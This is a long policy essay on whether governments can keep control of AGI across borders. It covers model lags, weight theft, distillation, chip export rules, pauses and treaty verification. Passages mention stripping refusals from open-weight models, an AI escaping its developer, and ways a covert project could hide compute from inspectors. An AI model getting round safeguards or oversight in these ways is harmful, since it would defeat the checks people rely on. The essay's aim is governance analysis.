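Even a law that specified exactly what officials may order would not bind a laboratory in another country. The US government can tell Anthropic to stop a training run, but it has no such authority over Mistral in Paris or Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. If several countries could build AGI at about the same time, a government might control every project on its own territory and still make few of the important decisions about AGI. How likely that is depends on how far other countries are behind the leader and how they keep up.

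### The lag behind the leading American models

Since jhallard estimated the Chinese lag at seven months in early 2026, several groups have measured how far Chinese and open-weight models trail:

- Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and compares the best open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves.
- CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, runs its own tests, some of them on problems it has never published. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matches a Chinese open-weight model to the American model it most resembles.
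- *How far behind are open models?* uses about 110 results from 17 benchmarks, eight of which keep their questions private.
- EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) describes a new Progress Index, which counts the days until an open-weight model reaches the level of an earlier closed one.

| Source | Followers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models since January | 4 months on average |
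| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (China) | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo (United States) | 177 days |

The type of test explains much of the disagreement. GLM-5.2 almost matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a set of high-school mathematics problems, scoring 98.6% to Mythos Preview's 99.5%. But on PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Easy tests hide differences between strong models, and developers can train on public questions, even by accident. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus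 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI, using its own software test, found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

For AGI, the private tests are probably the better guide, because research consists largely of problems whose answers nobody has published.

Epoch AI's figure of four months may also understate how long a follower would need to catch up. The average gap was 8 points on its index, and Epoch AI estimated in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The closed models apparently did it in four because they had recently been improving faster than usual.

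Reactions to new Chinese models have swung much more than these measurements. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said the model had "all but erased" the American lead, citing tests in which it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap in scores had fallen to 6% in June, from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Converting such a percentage into a lag in months requires knowing how fast the scores are rising.

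*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published within a week of K3's release, found that K3 was behind the best models at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of turning 41 known browser flaws into attacks, K3 was never able to run code of its choice on the target, while the best models managed this for 20 flaws on average. But K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and it did better than GLM-5.2, which was only a month older.

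In October, Moonshot came closer to the frontier with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (both 53) and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 (58). By early December, after OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models, EconoTimes put it 11 to 12 points behind the leaders. (Kimi's own score in the later account is only 46 or 47, so Artificial Analysis had presumably changed its scale.)

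A company that is behind therefore looks strongest on the day it releases a model. If it is six months behind that day and releases a model every six months, it will be almost a year behind just before its next release. Other companies in the same country may release models in between, which makes the national gap steadier than any one company's.

Seven months still seems a reasonable estimate of the lag on hard, unfamiliar tasks, and four months is an optimistic one for the followers. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. The most capable internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic are probably further ahead, though Chinese companies may have internal models too.

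### Independent research abroad

A government can do least about research that foreigners carry out on their own. It can withhold chips, software and investment, or offer the foreign government something in return for restraint, but it cannot give orders to a foreign laboratory.

Pressuring one foreign company achieves little if others can take its place. When CAISI tested an earlier Moonshot model in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the country's frontier. A year later, *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasted three American "frontier champions" with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China.

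These companies can build capable models without being rich by American standards. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, yet CAISI judged that its GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Chinese models can also be cheap to use. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model, on five of seven benchmarks. If Washington's control delayed American models or made them harder to get, customers could use Chinese ones instead.

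Europe has fewer contenders. In late October 2026, according to The Next Web, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Large 4 is evidence that Mistral can train very large models, but weaker evidence that it is close to AGI, because the number of parameters is a poor measure of ability. Mistral relies on chips from the American company Nvidia, so the US government could slow it down, though this would cause a quarrel with an ally.

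### Open-weight releases

A government can stop an open-weight release only before it happens, and only if the company is within its jurisdiction. The US government could have told Amazon not to release Ergo, but it had no such power over Moonshot, which launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights 12 days later. Moonshot posted them on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Hugging Face is an American company, so US officials could order it to remove the files, but people who already had copies could share them from servers in other countries.

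A government that watches for enormous clusters would not notice someone running Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the model needs very few chips. At one byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, the weights would fit in the memory of 16 Nvidia B300 chips, or two standard servers. Renting these would cost about $115 an hour, based on the late November price of $7.19 per chip per hour in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

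Users who run a model themselves can also strip out the refusals its developer trained into it. Reducing the hacking material in a model's training is more durable. Moonshot did this for K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). GLM-5.2 never refused in ten of CAISI's tests of developing software attacks, so users would not need to strip out refusals for those tasks.

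A government may be able to keep a capability to itself only briefly, even when domestic companies develop it. In June the US government cut foreigners off from Claude Fable 5. By early December anyone in the world could download Ergo, an American model that had reached the same level on one benchmark index. One index is thin evidence, and Ergo does not equal Fable 5 in every respect. It also trails the latest frontier models, passing 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test against 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI. But Washington did not stop Ergo's release, so in this case the capability spread because of a choice made in the US, not because the government lacked power abroad.

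### Stolen weights

Stealing the model's weights could remove the lag within hours. A 2.8-terabyte file takes a little over six hours to copy over a connection of one gigabit a second. If the laboratory limited all outgoing traffic from the servers holding the weights to ten megabits a second, copying the file would take 26 days, giving guards much longer to notice the theft.

A government can do more to prevent the theft of model weights than to stop independent research abroad, since the weights sit on its own territory. It can vet staff, share intelligence about spies, move the most valuable models into secure facilities, and require companies to limit access to the weights. In the RAND study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack model weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building. They concluded that defending against the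 most capable states would take years of further investment.

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres for the benefit of China. Those documents could help someone build a cluster, but stolen model weights would let a rival start using the model at once. The thief would still need chips to run the model at scale, and might struggle to improve it without knowing the methods used to develop it. But if the model could do AI research, the thief could use it to help with those improvements.

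### Training on a rival's outputs

A developer can learn from a stronger model without stealing it. In distillation, it sends that model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

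Distillation is not illegal in itself, so most of the defence has come from the companies, which can close accounts and make their models' answers less useful for training. These measures now seem to work to some extent. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but delayed it, and a person familiar with the project told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot has started distilling Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. One careless company can therefore undo much of the others' work, which is a reason for a government to impose the same rules on all of them.

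Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, may not transfer every skill equally well. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this may explain why K3 is so much worse at hacking than one would expect from its general scores. That is plausible but unproven, since Moonshot might instead have chosen to focus on other skills.

Outsiders can distil a model only if they can query it. If the first AGI stayed inside the company that built it, rivals would have no outputs to train on until somebody released, leaked or stole it. Keeping a model internal therefore makes it harder for foreigners to copy, as well as harder for officials to see.

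### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers have got around the rules by smuggling chips in and renting chips in other countries.

Nobody has a reliable count of the smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand reached China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 chips might be enough for a frontier training run if one developer had them all, but they would be much less useful for that if they were spread across many buyers in small batches.

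Renting was legal and easier. A Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything, and Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3, according to a report in The Information that Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, summarises. In November 2026 the US government tried to close this gap. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, announced a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November. It works roughly as follows:

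1. A company that wants to supply advanced American chips to a data centre abroad has to find out who will use them.
2. If the data centre provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, the supplier needs a licence. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore counts as Chinese.
3. "Significant" means more than the power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.
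4. Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand also need a licence, whoever the customer is, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule makes it harder for chip factories to produce advanced chips for designers the US government has not approved. Without this restriction, a Chinese company cut off from Nvidia's chips could design its own and have a factory abroad make them.

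The threshold is well below the 10,000 or more chips that a frontier training run may need. Going by Cornelißen's description, a developer could in principle rent just under the limit in each of 14 data centres. But training one model across 14 sites would be slow and awkward, and the extra licences for five countries should make the chips harder to find.

Early signs suggest that the rule matters. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that losing all its overseas compute could lengthen the interval between its major models from six months to a year or more. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027. The rental price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and late November, and Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports that the government and the American laboratories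 are clamping down at the same time, so the rule's effect is hard to separate from that of the safeguards against distillation.

*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months in its headline. These are predictions, mostly from anonymous insiders, about a rule barely a week old. Chinese companies also have reason to exaggerate the damage if they want Beijing's help, or to play it down if they are raising money. In the slightly longer run, the rule gives China a stronger incentive to make its own chips, which Washington could not withhold.

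### Researchers who move

Export controls can do little to stop researchers who move abroad from using what they remember. The best researchers are also in great demand, and jhallard estimates that one at the 99th percentile may earn 50 times as much as one at the 75th. A government can refuse visas, prosecute people who take secrets, and bar foreigners from sensitive work, as the US government briefly did at Anthropic in June. But a democracy cannot easily stop its own citizens from taking jobs abroad, and rules that make foreign researchers unwelcome may send them to the laboratories the government most wants to hold back.

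China depends less on returning researchers than many Americans assume. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of about 200 people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. So the United States could keep every researcher it has and still face a capable rival. Losing researchers would matter more if a few of them took with them knowledge of a breakthrough that nobody in China had made.

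### What a halt would cost

Halting frontier research is the most drastic thing a government could do with its control. Suppose the United States stops for 12 months and a rival seven months behind keeps up its usual pace. The rival draws level after seven months and is five months ahead when the halt ends. More generally:

rival's final lead = length of the halt × rival's pace during it − starting lag

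The rival's pace is 1 if it continues as before and 0.5 if it progresses half as fast. The results of a 12-month halt vary a lot with both the pace and the starting lag:

| Rival's pace | Starting 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 10 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 11 months ahead | 8 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| 1 | 8 months ahead | 5 months ahead | 2 months ahead |
| 0.75 | 5 months ahead | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |
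| 0.5 | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind | 4 months behind |

The rival is unlikely to keep a constant pace, because followers distil the leader's models, read its papers and see which methods are worth trying. During a halt there would be nothing new to copy. The rival might slow only a little at first, since it could still learn from models that were already public, but it would slow more as it caught up and had to develop its own methods. If it kept its full pace for seven months and then slowed to half, it would finish two and a half months ahead instead of five.

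Chip controls could slow the rival further. If Moonshot's interval between major models doubled and each model brought the same improvement as before, its pace would halve. A country seven months ahead could then halt for a year and still be a month ahead. This assumes that every other Chinese developer slowed as much as Moonshot, and that the rival did not respond to the halt with a crash programme. The rival could also go faster than before if it hired researchers left idle by the halt.

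If the rival released open-weight models, American laboratories could study them and build on them when they resumed work after the halt. They might then make up a five-month deficit in less time than the rival took to create it. They could not do this if the rival kept its new AI internal.

A halt does the least damage to a country's position when it is shorter than the country's lead. With a seven-month lead, the United States could stop for six months and still be a month ahead, even if its rival did not slow down. After a takeoff began, a halt would sacrifice much more, because the leading country could make as much progress in one month as the country behind it made in many.

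A government could control AGI research without halting it, however, and its decisions would set it back in the race with other countries only to the extent that they slowed its own laboratories.

### Falling costs and concentrated chips

The falling cost of using AI does not show that almost anyone will soon be able to build AGI, because someone has to train the model first. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

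Better algorithms lower the cost of training a model of a given quality only about threefold a year, on the estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Suppose the first AGI takes $10 billion to train. Here is what a later developer might pay for an equally good model if the price of compute stayed the same, next to the figures that someone would get by wrongly applying the 13-fold rate:

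| Years later | Threefold yearly fall | 13-fold yearly fall (wrong for training) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.3 billion | $770 million |
| 2 | $1.1 billion | $59 million |
| 3 | $370 million | $4.6 million |

After two years, a large company or a medium-sized country could afford the project on the first estimate, and a university might be able to on the second. Cheaper chips and distillation could bring the true cost below the figures in the first column, but a developer would also have to pay for failed experiments and skilled staff.

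*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The falling cost of matching existing systems therefore helps followers catch up much more than it helps them reach a new level first.

To build AGI, developers need a great many chips in one place, and chips are much more concentrated in a few countries than the ability to do research. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their list of AI clusters and China about 15%. The list covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, so the shares are rough. American companies also design most of the best chips, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of them.

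This gives Washington more influence over foreign AI than any other single government has. Chip controls slow independent research and attempts to rebuild a laboratory abroad, but they hardly affect someone who downloads a finished model and rents two servers. Washington would also have less influence if AGI turns out to need a clever method and only a moderate amount of compute, because the smaller Chinese clusters would then be big enough.

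### Whether control of the first AGI is enough

Suppose the US government controls the first AGI, and a year later weaker AGIs exist in several other countries. Whether the government's control has failed depends partly on how fast takeoff is.

The earlier feedback model, in which progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below, gives a rough estimate of the timing. At r = 1.5, the leader finishes ten doublings of software efficiency in 4.4 months, more than seven months before the follower starts. Whoever controls the leader may then be able to decide whether the follower starts.

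At r = 0.7, the leader completes only five doublings in the first year and is partway through the sixth. Its software is then some 40 times as efficient as at the start, which is a large lead over a follower just beginning. But each doubling takes longer than the last, so the follower steadily closes the gap. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, after 53.5 months, the follower has finished its ninth. A year's head start has shrunk to less than a twofold advantage. (This assumes that both have the same amount of compute. The country with more chips would keep a larger lead.)

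Even a large lead would not prevent all the harm that a weaker AGI could do. A criminal could break into a hospital's computers with any AI that is better than the hospital's defences, even if stronger AIs exist. The government could use its year to give defenders early access to the stronger model, so that they can find and fix flaws before anyone else can exploit them. Anthropic tried something similar when it offered Mythos to selected organisations. But software that nobody updates would remain vulnerable, and defences against biological weapons take much longer to build than a software patch. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models it tested.

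The government could also try to stop the weaker systems from appearing. It might use the first AGI to hack and disable foreign data centres, or threaten the countries that own them. Either could start a war with a nuclear power, so a government might reasonably prefer to live with a rival's AGI. If it neither stops these systems nor reaches an agreement with their governments, then a year after the first AGI it may still make every important decision about its own system but have no control over the others.

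## Whether governments acting together could keep control

A government that cannot give orders to a foreign laboratory can still make a deal with that laboratory's government. If the United States and China each kept their own companies in check, it would matter much less that both countries could build AGI. Three proposals for achieving this are a speed limit that rivals verify, a shared ability to halt AI everywhere, and threats to sabotage anyone who races ahead.

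### A speed limit that rivals can check

The most detailed plan is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026 whose authors call it Plan A. They present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains the core of it in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), and later steps come from an interview with Kokotajlo by Rodriguez and Cox:

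1. The two governments tell chip designers and factories to supply AI chips only to licensed customers, and both send inspectors. This is feasible because only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories can make them.
2. They use sales records to trace the chips that already exist.
3. They move almost all chips into licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors can check what the chips are doing. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop and would add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of a new data centre.
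4. Both countries ban runaway automated AI research and put a ceiling on AI's abilities, which they raise together.
5. Companies publish their research methods but keep their weights private.
6. Each country puts its new data centres where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada.

Each of the two governments regulates its own companies while the other watches, so there is no global regulator. In the mid-2030s, they pause development when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and they don't resume until researchers know how to make more capable AI safe.

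Plan A would remove many of the ways companies could evade control. A laboratory could not hide an internal model from auditors in its own data centre, and it would face the same rules if it moved to China. The ban on runaway research would also be in force before a takeoff began, so officials would not have to write one during it. But neither the American nor the Chinese government would control AGI alone. The United States would need China's agreement to raise the ceiling, and China could shut down most American compute.

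One reader of the announcement doubted that companies would stay private under such a deal. The reader argued that a government would take them over if it believed superintelligence was this dangerous. That may be right, but a takeover would make the plan easier to enforce at home.

### How much compute a cheater could hide

According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. Alexander puts the share of existing chips that inspectors could find at 98.5%. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If 1% to 1.5% of these stayed hidden, that would be about 200,000 to 300,000 chips, enough for a frontier training run if one cheater held them all and could link them together.

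Public researchers have so far found much less than 98.5%. Epoch AI has traced 78% of the chips to the company that owns them, but has identified the buildings for only 15%. It looked only for large facilities, and two governments could demand records it has never seen, so inspectors should do far better. Still, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each, so it recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of looking for data centres. Hiding 300,000 chips this way would take 60 sites, and someone at any of them could reveal the secret. Training one model across 60 sites would also be slow.

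Inspectors have other methods, including infrared images and the records of companies that supply cooling and power equipment. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), inspectors using these methods would probably struggle to detect a site that is underwater or otherwise well hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) says it is unclear whether anyone could build an underwater data centre big enough to train a frontier model.

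Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs: stopping violations at monitored sites, getting new chips into those sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous AI shrinks. Controlling new chips is much easier, because only three companies make the high-speed memory the chips need and only one, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. If governments controlled all new chips, inspectors would have to search for hidden ones only once, when the deal began.

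Better algorithms would gradually weaken any such deal. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given model threefold a year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would fit in a hidden cluster of 5,000 chips in less than three years. A run that takes a million chips would fit in less than five. If algorithms improved half as fast, both periods would double, but they would still be shorter than a deal meant to last a decade.

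Plan A therefore also tries to slow down algorithms. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's announcement, a LessWrong reader imagined how this might go. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about a method that makes its AI nicer to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, some of whom are busy with complaints about an ocean data centre harming fish, and by the time it contacts its Indian counterpart, several other companies have copied the method. The reader doubted that regulators could slow progress more than twofold. The story is invented but believable, and in it companies evade control without openly breaking the deal.

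### How far behind a hidden project would be

AI Futures Project assumes that a covert Chinese project has compute equal to 500,000 H100s, while the world has the equivalent of 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of it used for AI research. It calculates that the covert project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. One reader found this baffling because the scenario's pause begins only about a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived.

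The group's answer is that the cheater has so little compute. This can be checked roughly with another of its estimates, cited in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, that ten times as much compute makes a takeoff about five times faster. If the rule also works in reverse, then:

hidden project's time = leading project's time × (leader's compute ÷ hidden compute)^0.7

The hidden project has 1/200 as much research compute as the whole world. But several companies would share the world's research compute. If the largest had a fifth of it, the hidden project would have 1/40 as much as that company.

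| Time the leader would need | 10 times less compute | 40 times less | 200 times less |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 5 months | 13 months | 3.4 years |
| Three months | 15 months | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| A year | 5 years | 13 years | 41 years |

If takeoff would have taken the leader a year, the cheater, with 40 times less compute, needs 13 years, which fits the group's estimate. If it would have taken the leader three months, the cheater needs a little over three years. So the claim that covert projects are slow depends on how fast takeoff would have been, and forecasts of that vary widely.

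Two other things could change these figures a lot. Companies would be publishing their research, so the cheater could use it. But a reader pointed out that AI chips mostly seem to fail after about five years of use, so a project that needed 13 years would have to keep smuggling in replacements.

However, the companies would be waiting at the agreed ceiling rather than racing, so the cheater would only have to get past it without anyone noticing. If somebody did notice in time, the declared projects could start again with far more compute and would probably win.

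### If the deal collapsed

Plan A pauses dangerous research while the world keeps building chips, because its authors think that progress through bigger computers is safer than progress through cleverer algorithms. Forethought compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. If the deal broke down, companies would resume with much more compute than they had when they stopped, and the takeoff would be much faster:

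| Deal collapses in | Compute compared with 2030 | A takeoff that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | About 100 times | 15 days |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | 14 hours |

The US government took about a day and a half to get Anthropic's models offline in June, a response time that would be short enough in 2033 but too long in 2040. Plan A could therefore prevent governments from losing control through a fast takeoff for as long as it lasted, but it could make a fast takeoff far more dangerous if the plan failed.

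To prevent a collapse, Plan A relies on each country being able to destroy the other's data centres. Chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the rival country. Forethought doubts that anyone could always detect a violation and destroy the compute within days, but its main worry is that governments would choose not to destroy it. A nuclear power hesitates to attack because it expects an attack in return, and China would hesitate to destroy American data centres for the same reason, even though Plan A depends on it carrying out the threat. The rival would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

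Forethought suggests that very reliable AI systems could bomb the data centres of a country that broke the deal, without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would do so by taking one of the most important decisions away from governments. Forethought also suggests that governments could freeze chip production first and let software improve slowly, since it is easier to build more chips later than to persuade people to destroy them. But software leaks to hidden projects more easily than chips do, so the choice depends partly on how many hidden projects there are.

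### A switch that governments build in advance

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. They could build it without agreeing to use it. MIRI would like them to use it eventually for a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades.

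The agenda describes three stages. Governments first need to be able to deal with an emergency, such as an AI that has escaped from its developer. They then need to hold a pause for months or years, which gives them time to build what they need for the third stage, a much longer moratorium. They could also agree on different levels of response in advance, so that they would not have to choose between doing nothing and stopping everything when a threat is smaller.

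If governments prepared a halt in advance, most of their response to a fast takeoff would be ready. Officials would still have to notice the danger and decide whether to act, but they would not have to draft a law, invent monitoring equipment or work out which foreign official to call. A halt is also easier to check than a limit on AI development, because it is much easier for an inspector to confirm that a data centre has no power than that it is training only permitted models.

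Hidden chips would be more of a problem if governments halted AI development, though. AI Futures Project points out that a secret project with 100,000 chips might gain a large advantage during a halt, but would gain little under Plan A, where everyone else has powerful AI. A reader replied that governments frightened enough to halt AI development would probably not cheat, and that robot factories or drone armies would be easy to see in a world without advanced AI.

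The same reader proposed destroying a large share of existing AI chips, along with the most advanced lithography machines and the factories that make the chips, and estimated that the world would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild. AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better. It would greatly reduce the danger of a sudden collapse, because nobody could race at full speed until they had rebuilt the supply chain. But rebuilding may take less time than estimated. Another reader cited reporting that China already had a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine in 2025 and wants it to make working chips by 2028.

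The MIRI agenda cites the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as cases in which countries gave up dangerous technology. It accepts that neither is a close match, because AI would bring large economic and military benefits well before the point at which governments had to stop, and that there is not yet enough political will for a halt. An off switch could prevent governments from losing control through either a fast takeoff or the spread of AGI across countries, but only if every important state took part.

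### Control by threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a way for states to restrain rivals without a treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a strike on its data centres. Each state holds back because it expects this response.

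Plan A's threat to destroy compute is a version of the same idea, as AI Futures Project acknowledged after a reader complained that it hadn't given credit. But Plan A also gives each side inspectors and an agreed rule to enforce. Without those, a government has to rely on spies to learn when a rival has gone too far, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as too far.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* makes two main criticisms. The first is that a state might not have time to discover a dangerous project and disable it before the project gains a decisive advantage. A state could plausibly do so while training takes many thousands of chips in a few enormous buildings. Success would be much less likely if the decisive progress came from software work inside a well-guarded laboratory and took three months.

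The second criticism is that laboratories would need security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the weights but weak enough to let a rival state watch the project and damage it. A government that followed the usual advice to lock down its laboratories would weaken the deterrent while protecting its weights.

States also might not attack. Another LessWrong reader noted that some Americans seriously advocated a preventive war against the Soviet nuclear programme, but the United States never launched one. The reader expected quiet interference instead, at a level too low to provoke retaliation. This might delay a rival by weeks or months, but it would not necessarily stop a determined one.

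Sabotage could give a government some influence over research abroad, where it has no legal power, but it does nothing to stop domestic companies from evading control. It also exposes the government's own project to attack, so a rival would effectively have some control over when that project stopped. The MIRI agenda rates the risk of war in this scenario as high.

### Agreement during a race

Each rival has a reason to cheat even if both would be better off keeping a deal. A LessWrong reader argued that fear of AI does not remove this incentive. Two frightened governments might agree on a stricter limit, but each could still gain by secretly exceeding it.

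How good inspections have to be depends on what the cheater stands to win. Cheating pays on average if:

chance of success × gain > chance of being caught × penalty

If inspectors had a 70% chance of catching a secret project, cheating would be worthwhile whenever the gain was more than 2.3 times the penalty. At 90%, the gain would have to be more than nine times the penalty. A leader who expected superintelligence to bring permanent dominance, and only sanctions if caught, might accept even those odds. The calculation changes if the leader also expects the AI to escape control, because then success may not be a gain. In the interview, Kokotajlo called this an "extreme disanalogy" with nuclear weapons, which are very unlikely to harm their owners by accident.

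A deal would also have to suit both the United States and China, which start from unequal positions. In Plan A, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%, according to Forethought. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports the objection that China would not accept staying behind and the United States would insist on staying ahead. He agrees that terms acceptable to both would be hard to find, but notes that many agreements looked impossible before they were signed.

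China's leaders may want something different from what would benefit most Chinese people. One reader thought that a treaty that made citizens much richer could still reduce the power of Xi Jinping and his circle. Another replied that the leaders' alternative was to lose the race to the United States, which might be worse for them. That is a reasonable argument for signing if they believe they are losing, but recent Chinese progress gives them some reason to think they aren't.

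Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested agreeing now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25%. People who expect rapid change could accept this because they expect the events to happen, and sceptics could accept it because they don't. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would keep the promise, since people have already ignored many supposed red lines for AI.

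Arms control gives mixed evidence about how long an agreement would last. Alexander notes that the START treaties between Washington and Moscow survived for decades, although Russia suspended the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Kokotajlo prefers to compare Plan A to the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the Manhattan Project. But those two countries shared an enemy that was already attacking one of them.

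*Plan A* puts the chance that it, or something like it, will happen at 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. The team told Axios, in *First look*, that they knew the politics were difficult but still thought it worth recommending what would actually be good.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would slow Chinese developers too, since they build on American progress, but the American lead would depend heavily on how much they slowed. If the United States went at half speed for the year it might take to develop monitoring equipment, and China did not slow down, a seven-month American lead would shrink to one month. If the equipment took two years, China would be five months ahead.
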